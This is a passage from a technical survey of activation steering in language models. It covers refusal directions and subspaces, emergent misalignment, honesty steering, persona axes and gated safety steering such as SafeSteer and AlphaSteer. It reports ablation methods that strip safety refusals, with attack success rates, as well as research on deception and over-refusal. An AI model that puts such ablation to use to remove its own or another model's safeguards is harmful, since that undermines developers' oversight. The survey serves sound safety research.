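Maskey and colleagues also report that false refusals occupy more dimensions, because PCA needed more components to cover 80% of the variance in their activations. This evidence is weaker because the prompts came from several tasks, so the variance includes every difference between tasks such as translation and code-breaking, whether or not it relates to refusal.

### Steering dimensionality

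Wang and colleagues turn the question into a definition that an experiment can test. They measure two scores for a subspace of dimension k:

- **S_add(k)** is the share of responses to harmless questions that refuse and are coherent, when they add a vector from the subspace.
- **S_abl(k)** is the share of responses to prompts that normally produce a refusal that do not refuse and are coherent, when they ablate the subspace.

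A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if both scores rise, or at least do not fall, as k increases to t, and then level off:

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

For example, scores of 0.60, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95 at k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 would suggest a dimensionality of three. Wang and colleagues also require the scores to be high enough to show reliable control, because a subspace that scored 0.05 at every k would satisfy both conditions with t = 1. They do not set a numerical cutoff for "reliable" or "approximately equal".

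Ablation is a more informative test than adding a vector. With SVD or PCA, the five-dimensional subspace contains the one-dimensional one, so a thorough search for the best vector to add cannot do worse in the larger subspace on the prompts used for the search. Ablating more dimensions, however, may damage the model and give worse results.

The experiments tested subspaces of dimension 1, 2, 3 and 5 on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using K-means, PCA and SVD to build the subspaces from 200 contrastive pairs. The addition tests used 50 harmless questions. The ablation tests used 50 prompts in each of four settings: harmful questions alone, harmful questions with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful questions with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything. The models answered each prompt three times, and another language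 model judged the answers.

Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models. Adding a single direction came close to the best score, and ablating a single direction suppressed refusal of harmful questions, even when the prompt told the model to refuse them. In Qwen, ablating three or five dimensions started to make the answers incoherent and lowered the score.

By contrast, five dimensions did not reliably control refusal on instruction in either model. For this kind of refusal, Wang and colleagues used the subspace built from refusing and compliant answers to harmless questions. In Llama, the K-means scores largely levelled off after three dimensions, but ablation remained ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed how the model refused but made its output substantially less coherent.

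Wang and colleagues' experiment shows only that these five dimensions were not enough for refusal on instruction, though they conclude that it needs many more. They took the activations at the end of a finished answer, so the subspace may capture what a written refusal looks like but little of what makes the model start one. The instruction also stays in the prompt, where attention can read it again for every new token. If refusal on instruction depends on this rereading, a larger subspace from the same pairs might not help. The levelling off in Llama is slight evidence for this, because a subspace that was merely too small should have kept improving.

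### More directions in Qwen 3

Winninger reached a different conclusion for safety refusal. He ablated one, three and five directions in four Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before answering, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, which does not. The table shows attack success rates, as fractions, for a single difference-in-means direction and for subspaces from his Recursive Feature Machine (RFM).

| Model | No ablation | Difference in means, 1 direction | RFM, 1 direction | RFM, 3 directions | RFM, 5 directions |
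|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

One direction accounted for most of the effect in the smallest Qwen 3 model but very little of it in the two largest. In Qwen 3 8B, the third and later directions clearly contributed. Two other methods of building a subspace also did better with five directions than with one, reaching 0.34 and 0.37.

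Winninger tested whether ablating random directions had the same effect. Ablating up to ten of them did not change the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models. In Qwen 3 1.7B, however, random ablation raised attack success from 0.22 to 0.45, so some of the effect in that model may come from general damage.

The random control is fairly weak for the larger models too, since ten random directions account for well under 1% of a typical activation's squared length. A stricter control would delete directions that the model uses heavily for something other than refusal. The result for Qwen 3 8B is still hard to dismiss, because the model kept its MMLU score and Winninger counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained harmful information, which a badly damaged model would struggle to produce.

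Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions, but five directions took Qwen 3 14B only to 0.19. Refusal in this model might occupy ten dimensions, one dimension that his method missed, or no fixed subspace. The model's MMLU score also fell, and he could not explain why.

### Why the answers differ

Wang et al. and Winninger disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that one direction has a large effect in Qwen 2.5. They disagree about the larger Qwen 3 models, which Wang et al. did not test.

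Model size cannot be the whole explanation. A single difference-in-means direction becomes weaker as Qwen 3 models grow, but Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The same method also scored 0.65 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.07 on Qwen 3 8B, which are nearly the same size. The larger cones of Wollschläger and colleagues don't support Winninger's view of size either, because a larger cone means that more directions work alone, whereas Winninger found that none of the single directions he tried worked well.

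Reasoning is a more promising explanation, as it is an obvious difference between the two Qwen generations. Winninger records activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Qwen 3 may then produce thousands of tokens, and could detect the danger again while reasoning. However, Qwen 3 1.7B also reasons, and one direction was enough to bring its attack success to 0.80. Perhaps reasoning protects only models that are good at it. Running the same Qwen 3 model with its reasoning mode on and off would directly test whether reasoning protects it.

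The two studies also score different outcomes. Wang and colleagues count a coherent answer that does not refuse, while Winninger also requires the answer to be harmful. A model that agrees to help but writes something useless would therefore count as a success only in Wang's study. This difference should make Winninger's figures lower for every model. His two automated judges also agreed only 84% of the time. Still, the same scoring gave 0.65 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so it would explain the 0.07 for Qwen 3 8B only if the newer model gave useless answers much more often.

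The two studies also ablate directions differently. Wang and colleagues remove each direction completely from the activations in the middle third of the layers. Winninger edits the weights that write to the residual stream, and removes the lesser directions only in part. Ablating his five directions therefore removes less than five full dimensions, which may have lowered the scores for Qwen 3 14B. Partial removal cannot explain why ablating one direction did so little, because he removes the first direction in full.

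His choice of layers might explain the poor result. He picks the layers where a classifier best separates harmful from harmless prompts, a method he calls extremely basic. Removing harmfulness from a layer where it is easy to detect may not change the model's behaviour. The prompts could matter just as much. When Joad and colleagues changed only the prompts used to find a direction, its effect on Gemma went from under 2% to 81%. A poor result with one direction may mean that the researcher has not found the right one.

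There is good evidence that one direction is enough to remove most safety refusals in the older chat models. But in Winninger's tests, Qwen 3 8B needed at least three directions before attack success passed 50%. Nobody has shown whether a better single direction exists for that model.

### Inducing refusal and removing it

In all of this work, one dimension is enough to make a model refuse. Any fixed addition to the activations is a single vector, so one dimension is enough if any such vector works. One vector was enough in each of Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, in both of Wang and colleagues' models, and in Qwen 3 8B, where Winninger steered with his first direction. Joad and colleagues found about ten vectors that worked in each of their models. For a developer who wants a model to refuse more often, the hard part is limiting refusal to the right requests.

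Removing refusal can take more than one direction, and the directions that help remove it need not be able to cause it. In Qwen 3 8B, Winninger's second direction produced some refusals before the output became nonsense, the third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth never caused a refusal at any strength he tried. Yet ablating these directions made a large difference when the first was also ablated, and a much smaller one when it was not.

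The findings of Pan and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Later layers may use clues in the lesser directions to compute the main refusal signal. If so, a model could rebuild that signal after an ablation unless the clues were removed too. Adding a single clue to a harmless request would do little, just as the word "imagine" doesn't normally make a model refuse. Nobody has tested this explanation on Qwen 3.

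Wang and colleagues say that ablation gives evidence that a direction is necessary for refusal. If a model refuses less without a direction, then that direction contributed to refusal in that model, on those prompts. But as the cones show, several directions can each pass this test, so passing it does not show that a direction is the single one that represents refusal.

### Repetitive training and concentrated refusal

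Refusing harmful requests is a varied behaviour, yet it depends heavily on one direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes this to the repetitive refusals in safety training data, many of which begin with the same words.

Training on a refusal adjusts the model to make its first token more likely. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

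g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the output vector for the first token r of the refusal, W contains the output vectors of all the tokens and p is the model's current prediction. If every refusal begins with the same token, the term −w_r is identical for every harmful prompt, whether it concerns bombs or fraud. Unless Wp cancels it, training pushes all those activations in a common direction.

Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The four example differences in the discussion of SVD have a stable rank of 68/64, or about 1.06. For a matrix that records only which token begins each refusal, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the most common token's share of the refusals. It is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same token, 2 if the most common token begins half of them, and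 5 if they are split equally among five tokens.

In experiments on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a width of 2,048, more varied refusal openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the gradients and in the activation changes they caused. Refusal also became harder to remove by ablating the difference in means. Varying the openings gives developers an easy way to make refusals more robust, though Labunets studied only one small model.

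The same account might explain part of the conflict over Qwen 3. Winninger notes that older models such as Llama 2 refused in predictable phrases, while Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse. The first token then reveals nothing about refusal, and training would have had to teach the difference between refusing and complying later in the response. If so, a direction taken just before the first token could miss much of that difference. Labunets' result also concerns ablating a single vector, so if refusals are spread over more dimensions, ablating all of those dimensions might still remove them.

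## Steering honesty and character in few dimensions

Refusal is a binary response to a request, but honesty and character can affect everything a model writes. Steering along a single direction can shift these broader behaviours too, sometimes strongly. It is much less clear how many dimensions they occupy, because compressing a steering vector often tests something other than that number.

### Emergent misalignment

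Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it.

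Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives two possible explanations for why fine-tuning on bad examples of a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The examples may be evidence about what kind of character is writing, and the model then plays that character everywhere. Or training may shift the model along directions that serve the narrow task and also happen to govern other behaviour. If the first explanation is right, something like a "bad character" subspace should exist before fine-tuning.

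### Compressing a misalignment vector

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering alone can reproduce the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. This is difference in means again, except that each pair of activations comes from two models instead of two prompts. They then added a multiple of the resulting vector to the original model's activations at four middle layers.

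The original model gave no harmful answers to the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The fine-tuned model gave coherent harmful answers to 19.8% of them, and the steered model to 23.3%. A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no effect. Steering with the insecure-code vector also increased harmful answers in five other models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

Cao and colleagues tested the compressed version only on Qwen3.5-27B. They subtracted the mean from the individual differences, kept the top k principal directions, and combined these into one vector per layer, weighting each direction by its share of the variance. They then rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. The harmful-answer rate was 0% with one direction, 3.8% with two, 7.0% with three, 8.6% with five, 13.4% with ten and 13.1% with fifteen. With the uncompressed vector,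 the rate was 23.3% in the main results but 33.5% in a comparison of layers with apparently the same settings, and they do not explain the gap. Ten directions therefore reproduced 58% or 40% of the effect, depending on which uncompressed rate is used.

They conclude that the harmful direction is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. But the uncompressed vector is already a single direction at each layer, so one dimension per layer is enough to produce the behaviour. The "rank 10" vector is also a single direction, and it is less effective.

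Centring may explain why it is less effective, since subtracting the mean can remove the shift that all the pairs share. Some of that shift must remain here, since ten directions had some effect, but losing part of it might explain why one direction had none. The effect also levels off after ten directions partly because the method gives less weight to later directions, which explain less variance. A better test would project the mean difference onto the top k directions and try each result at several strengths. Strength matters a great deal. At another set of layers, the full vector scored 37.4% at strength 2.5 and 0% at strength 5, where almost all the output was incoherent.

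Because the full vector works in the original model, that model's later layers can already turn the shift into harmful behaviour, and fine-tuning need not have built a new mechanism. However, this behaviour may be little more than a loss of refusal. StrongREJECT consists of direct harmful requests, and Cao and colleagues note that emergently misaligned models can still refuse those. Li and colleagues found that vectors for quite different traits also weaken refusal.

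*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten principal components hold 60–70% of what it calls the misalignment information in fine-tuned agents that process images and text. This figure is a share of variance, which can be a poor predictor of behaviour. In the Qwen3.5-27B results, the direction with the most variance produced no harmful answers.

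### A persona subspace that precedes fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for a bad-character subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misaligning fine-tuning. The model processed each response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf kept the top four directions out of 5,120 for each of four unrelated domains. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score about 0.0008.

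Adding this structure to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and nearly all responses remained coherent. Ablating it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while ablating a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Ablating the structure only after fine-tuning removed just 36% of the misalignment.

This is the best evidence here that emergent misalignment uses a low-dimensional structure the model already has. But the ablation that prevented general misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.90 to zero. Perhaps the ablated model could not portray a bad adviser, which would leave nothing to generalise. The random control is also weak, for the same reason as in Winninger's tests, and all the results come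 from one model.

### Honesty along one direction

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to restore good behaviour. In each of their 50 training scenarios, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. The system prompt instructed the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. A logistic regression classifier learned to separate honest from dishonest answers by their average activations. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, give the honesty direction v, and its decision boundary gives a threshold m.

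Write ρ = ⟨h, v⟩ for a token's position along the honesty direction. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of steering:

- **Fixed:** add the same multiple of v to every token.
- **Target:** if ρ < m, set h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, which moves the token to a position s typical of honest answers.
- **Mirror:** if ρ < m, set h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, which reflects the token across the threshold when α = 1.

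Suppose m = 0, s = 5 and α = 1. A clearly dishonest token at −3 moves 8 units under the target method and 6 under the mirror method. A borderline token at −0.1 moves 5.1 units under the target method but only 0.2 under the mirror method.

In Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary text falls near or below the threshold even when honesty is not at issue, so borderline tokens matter. A judge compared the steered model's answers to general requests with the unsteered model's, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss. The mirror method scored about 42%, and the other two about 9%. But on Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved the model's capabilities.

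When a system prompt told Llama to deceive, its honesty score was about 23 out of 100. Steering along one direction raised the score to between 62 and 77, recovering roughly 55–75% of the gap to the score of about 93 when the prompt asked for honesty. Coherence stayed at 87–89, partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. In longer conversations, the model repeated itself most under fixed steering and least under mirror steering.

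They then used the same honesty direction in situations unlike the training scenarios: MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must deceive the other players, the crewmates. In the game, they steered only the impostors.

| Test on Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Crewmates' win rate in *Among Us* | 49% | 95% | 80% |
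| Honesty on MASK after misaligning fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In a further test, an investigator tried to uncover behaviors that fine-tuned models would not disclose. It succeeded 80–90% of the time with this form of steering, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

The target method had the largest gains on MASK and in *Among Us*, but it damaged Llama's ordinary answers far more than the mirror method did. Some of the impostors' losses may therefore come from playing badly. The MASK results are harder to explain by this damage, and they show that an honesty direction taken from the original model can still work after harmful fine-tuning.

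That fine-tuning damaged more than the model's honesty. Training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Honesty steering reduced the rate to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method. The steered model was more honest on MASK than the original, which scored 56.3%, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned, because a model can give reckless advice without being dishonest.

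### The assistant axis

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that prompts a model to show a trait strongly or weakly, has a judge score the responses, and takes the difference in mean activation over the response tokens. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues apply a similar approach to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had three models play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a jester, and averaged the activations for each role.

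Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance among the resulting role vectors. So few components were enough for hundreds of characters partly because each vector averages many responses, which cancels most of the variation in content. In ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations.

The largest component was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lay at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost at the other. The default assistant lay near the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore define the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

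Models moved away from the assistant end during therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, but stayed close to it when helping with code. The further a model had moved, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52. But distance alone did not determine harmfulness, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role at about the same distance from the assistant end.

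To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for its position along the axis:

h′ = h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With τ = 2 and v of length 1, an activation at −1 along v moves up to 2, and one at 5 stays at 5. They set τ close to the default assistant's average position. Limiting activations at a single layer was not enough to be useful, so they did it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, along one dimension at each layer.

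The intervention cut harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Without the intervention, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. After a 60% cut, more than a quarter of the jailbreaks would still succeed.

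Nadaf's persona subspace overlaps with the assistant direction (mean cosine similarity 0.57), but the ablation still prevented misalignment after the overlap was removed. Becoming reckless therefore seems to involve more than moving away from the assistant, which fits the difference between the angel and the demon.

### Combining several traits

A developer may want a model to be honest, warm and concise at once. Adding a vector for each trait makes the vectors interfere with each other unless they are perpendicular. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, adding both moves the activation 1 + c units along each. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" in Llama-3.2-3B, so adding both would give 0.55 units of each. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a similarity of 0.46, which would give 1.46 units. Trait vectors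 also differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest can dominate the sum.

Steering one trait can change another less than the similarity of their vectors implies. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. Interference is still a practical problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two vectors together reduced trait expression by at least 15%, and that one trait often dominated.

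Putting the vectors at different layers does not avoid the problem. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), the earlier vector changes the activations that reach the later layer. The second vector was found using unsteered activations, so it may no longer point towards its trait.

Another remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular by subtracting from one its component along the other. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, this leaves the altered vector with 80% of its length, and the outcome depends on which trait keeps its original vector. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduces interference but does not eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy remained entangled, partly because the data contained almost no examples that were warm without being sycophantic, and changing the vectors' geometry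 cannot make up for those missing examples.

Ghasemi and colleagues instead build one subspace for all the traits, with two directions per trait, so three traits need at most six dimensions. At each token, their method checks which traits the activation opposes and combines those traits' directions into a target. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the target without changing its length. An optional small addition strengthens traits that the rotation barely affects. The part outside the subspace stays the same at that point in the network.

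On a benchmark of personality traits, adding a vector to Llama-3.2-3B's activations raised the score for a single trait by 1.26 points out of 10, but summing three vectors raised the average by only 0.41. Steering in the joint subspace raised these scores by 2.56 and 1.83. A single trait has no other traits to interfere with, so the larger gain there must have another cause. It may come from steering at every layer, which is possible because rotation does not lengthen activations. The joint subspace also seems to reduce interference, since it kept 71% of its gain when the number of traits rose to three, compared with 33% for summed vectors. The benefit was less clear for conversational tones. With three tones at once, summing scored slightly higher in two of the three models, although the joint subspace raised the tones more evenly.

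Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, use a different kind of subspace, spanned by the main directions in which a model's activations vary over 500 prompts. They project the vectors for eight harmful conversational traits onto this subspace to try to discard the parts of each vector that would push activations into regions the model does not normally use. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B at a fixed steering strength. Without steering, coherence was 90.2 out of 100.

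| Dimensions kept | Coherence | Change in trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.3 | −3.1 |
| 32 | 89.6 | −0.2 |
| 64 | 89.2 | +3.6 |
| 128 | 86.2 | +10.7 |
| 256 | 83.5 | +15.9 |
| All 4,096 | 4.8 | +27.4 |

With up to 32 dimensions, the changes are within the noise, since unsteered runs of the same model scored from 10.6 to 15.2. With 64 dimensions the score was 18.8, only a little above that range. The traits needed far more dimensions here than in the joint subspace of Ghasemi and colleagues, probably because the two subspaces come from different data. Directions that separate a trait from its opposite can capture it in one or two dimensions, but the main directions of ordinary activations may mostly reflect subject and wording, so a subspace built from them may contain little of the trait until it is large.

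Projection also shortens each vector, so keeping fewer dimensions means steering more weakly. Weaker steering cannot fully explain the better coherence, because at higher strengths several projected vectors matched the full vectors' trait score with much more coherent text. But Chia and colleagues did not test the full vectors at any lower strength, which might also have left the model coherent.

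## Applying the subspace while the model runs

A developer who has found a refusal direction still has to decide when to use it. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested adding a refusal vector for every input. Llama-3.1-8B then resisted all the jailbreaks tested, but it answered only 4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 92.4%. These questions look dangerous, such as one about killing a Python process. Gemma 2 9B could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems.

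Practical methods therefore vary the intervention with the input. Most use a gate, a test on the model's activations that determines whether to steer and how strongly.

### On-off and two-way gates

In the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues, which they call CAST, the gate is either on or off. They compute a condition vector c from harmful and harmless prompts, separately from the refusal vector v, and apply

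h′ = h + f·αv, where f = 1 if cos(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here α is the steering strength, θ is a threshold and proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. The cosine between h and proj_c h equals |⟨h, c⟩| / (‖h‖‖c‖), which ignores the sign of ⟨h, c⟩. If c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, and (0, 5) scores 0.

A grid search selects the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, it selected steering when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048, meaning the activation was nearly at right angles to the condition vector.

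Conditional steering raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, and refusals of harmless prompts from zero to 2.2%. One direction for detecting harm and one for refusing were enough on these prompts. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, and the harmful ones covered the same 45 categories as in training, so this was a fairly easy test of harm detection.

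Because the condition is separate from the refusal vector, a developer can use it to write rules for when the model refuses. Lee and colleagues combined conditions to make a model refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They also reversed the comparison so that a model answered questions on one topic and refused everything else. This worked better when the permitted topic was very different in meaning from the others.

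*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) addresses the opposite problem, models that refuse too much. It adds the refusal vector if a request seems harmful and subtracts it if the request seems harmless.

To classify a request, SCANS appends an agreeable word such as "Sure" and records how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the added word. It then compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B, it classifies the request as harmful if the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over the middle and late layers, is 0.75 or more. The reasoning is that agreeing to a harmful request should move the activation differently from agreeing to a harmless one, even if both requests contain the word "kill".

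SCANS cut Llama 2 7B's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 58% to 9.2%. It also cut refusals of harmful questions from 100% to 93.5% and lowered the model's MMLU score from 47.2 to 40.5. Llama 2 13B lost only 0.6 points on MMLU.

### SafeSteer's safety subspace

Conditional steering and SCANS use the same refusal vector for every input. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a new vector for each input and uses a subspace to refine it. The paper studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, so an attacker can hide part of a request in a picture.

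SafeSteer first runs the model on the input with and without a safety prefix, a short text beginning "As an AI assistant". The difference between the two activations at one layer is the raw steering vector:

v_raw = a(with prefix) − a(without prefix)

Beforehand, Zeng and colleagues collect raw vectors from many harmful and harmless inputs, stack them in a matrix and apply SVD. The top D singular directions form the columns of a matrix B and span what they call the safety subspace. When a new input arrives, SafeSteer splits its raw vector into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it, amplifies the first and damps the second:

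v_final = γ_amp BBᵀv_raw + γ_sup (v_raw − BBᵀv_raw)

Suppose the raw vector is (3, 4, 0), the subspace is the first axis, and the factors are 1.5 inside the subspace and γ_sup = 0.5 outside it. The part inside grows from 3 to 4.5 and the part outside shrinks from 4 to 2, which gives (4.5, 2, 0). The subspace's share of the squared length rises from 9/25, or 36%, to 20.25/24.25, or 84%. SafeSteer therefore favours a few dimensions, but the final vector can still have a component outside them unless γ_sup is zero.

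A small neural network then reads the last token's activations from the final few layers and estimates the probability p that the input is malicious. The estimate sets both the strength and the sign of the steering:

α = α_init(2p − 1)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v_final/‖v_final‖

With α_init = 1, a p of 0.9 gives a strength α of 0.8, a p of 0.5 gives zero and a p of 0.1 gives −0.8. When α is positive, SafeSteer adds the vector to the activation and a safety prefix to the response. When α is negative, it subtracts the vector and omits the prefix, to try to make the answer more informative. A strength of 0.8 is a large intervention because the added vector is 80% as long as the activation. SafeSteer steers only the first tokens of the response, and steering 30 tokens worked best on LLaVA-v1.5, one of the three models tested.

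The formula divides v_final by its length, so only the ratio of the two factors matters. In the example, factors of 3 and 1 would have the same effect as 1.5 and 0.5.

SafeSteer computes its raw vectors by comparing inputs with and without the prefix, so their main directions are the main effects of the prefix, which may include tone or simply the presence of extra text. This comparison does not contrast harmful inputs with harmless ones, so the information about harm comes from the classifier.

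### How much the subspace contributes

Zeng and colleagues tested SafeSteer on 40 requests about illegal activity, presenting each once with a blank image and once with each of seven jailbreak methods. SafeSteer cut the average attack success rate from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-v1.5, from 25.6% to 1.8% on MiniGPT-4, and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL. Scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary visual tasks, rose by 1.7 points on LLaVA-v1.5 and fell by 0.3 points or less on the other two models.

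They also added the components to LLaVA-v1.5 one at a time:

| Components in use | Successful attacks out of 320 | Attack success rate | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 68 | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Prefix only when the classifier detects harm | 68 | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| The same, plus the raw steering vector | 43 | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| The same, plus the subspace step | 35 | 10.9% | 29.7 |
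| The same, plus variable strength | 19 | 5.9% | 29.8 |

The prefix stopped 133 of the 182 attacks that the full system stopped, and the classifier recovered nearly all the utility lost to the prefix. Adding the subspace step stopped eight more attacks, and utility rose by 1.7 points. If the runs with and without this step had been independent samples, a difference of eight attacks would be about one standard error. Zeng and colleagues used the same requests in both runs, which should make the comparison more precise, but eight attacks are still little evidence for the step the method is named after.

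The table lacks an obvious baseline, sending a fixed refusal whenever the classifier detects harm. The classifier separated jailbreaks from MM-Vet questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993 or more, so a fixed refusal might stop most of the attacks without steering. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one.) Steering would have a clearer advantage on borderline inputs, where the model can still answer after a weak push.

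Zeng and colleagues varied the dimension of the subspace on LLaVA-v1.5 and found that five dimensions gave the lowest attack success and the highest utility. They explain that the first few directions capture the core safety signal, while later ones account for less variance and are more likely to be noise.

The result would have much the same shape even if the later directions were not noise, though the noise account is plausible. When D = 0, the whole raw vector lies outside the subspace and SafeSteer shrinks it evenly; when D equals the hidden width, the whole vector lies inside and SafeSteer enlarges it evenly. Dividing by length then reduces both cases to plain steering with the raw vector. So if the subspace step helps at any dimension, the best dimension must lie between these extremes, and performance must return to the raw vector's level as D grows to the hidden width.

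The early peak, at five dimensions, is informative, but it comes from one model, and the differences between dimension counts come from a step whose total measured benefit was eight attacks. One could test the noise explanation directly by steering with only the sixth to tenth directions and checking whether they have any effect.

Five dimensions do not contradict the evidence that one is enough for refusal in many models, because SafeSteer's vector changes with the input.

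### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

Sheng and colleagues replace the separate gate with a matrix. AlphaSteer computes the vector it adds from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the strength and Δ is a d × d matrix. They want Δh to be close to zero for harmless inputs and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

For the first requirement, let the columns of H_b be the activations of many harmless prompts. The aim is

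ΔH_b = 0

which holds when every row of Δ is at right angles to every harmless activation. The vectors with this property make up the null space of H_b. One can find them from the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ, a d × d matrix however many prompts there are. For an eigenvector u of length 1, the eigenvalue is

uᵀH_bH_bᵀu = ‖H_bᵀu‖²

The eigenvalue of H_bH_bᵀ for a unit eigenvector u is the sum of the squared components of the harmless activations along u, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no harmless activation has a component in that direction. If the columns of U are the orthonormal eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, then P = UUᵀ projects onto the null space and PH_b = 0. Setting Δ = MP therefore gives ΔH_b = 0 for any matrix M.

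Eigenvalues from about 14,000 real prompts shrink towards zero with no clear cutoff, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 2,458 of the 4,096 dimensions free and protects the other 1,638. Harmless activations have small components in the free dimensions, so the added vector is nearly, but not exactly, zero for them.

The second requirement determines M. Let the columns of H_m be the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts, and let R be a matrix whose columns are all copies of r. AlphaSteer minimises

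‖MPH_m − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

The first term is small when the method adds roughly r to each harmful activation. The second discourages large entries, which would fit the training prompts too closely, and α here sets the weight of that penalty. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

M = R(PH_m)ᵀ[PH_m(PH_m)ᵀ + αP]⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse.

The solution is simpler than it looks. Since every column of R equals r, the matrix factors into Δ = rwᵀ, where w is a single vector in the free subspace. The update becomes

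h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

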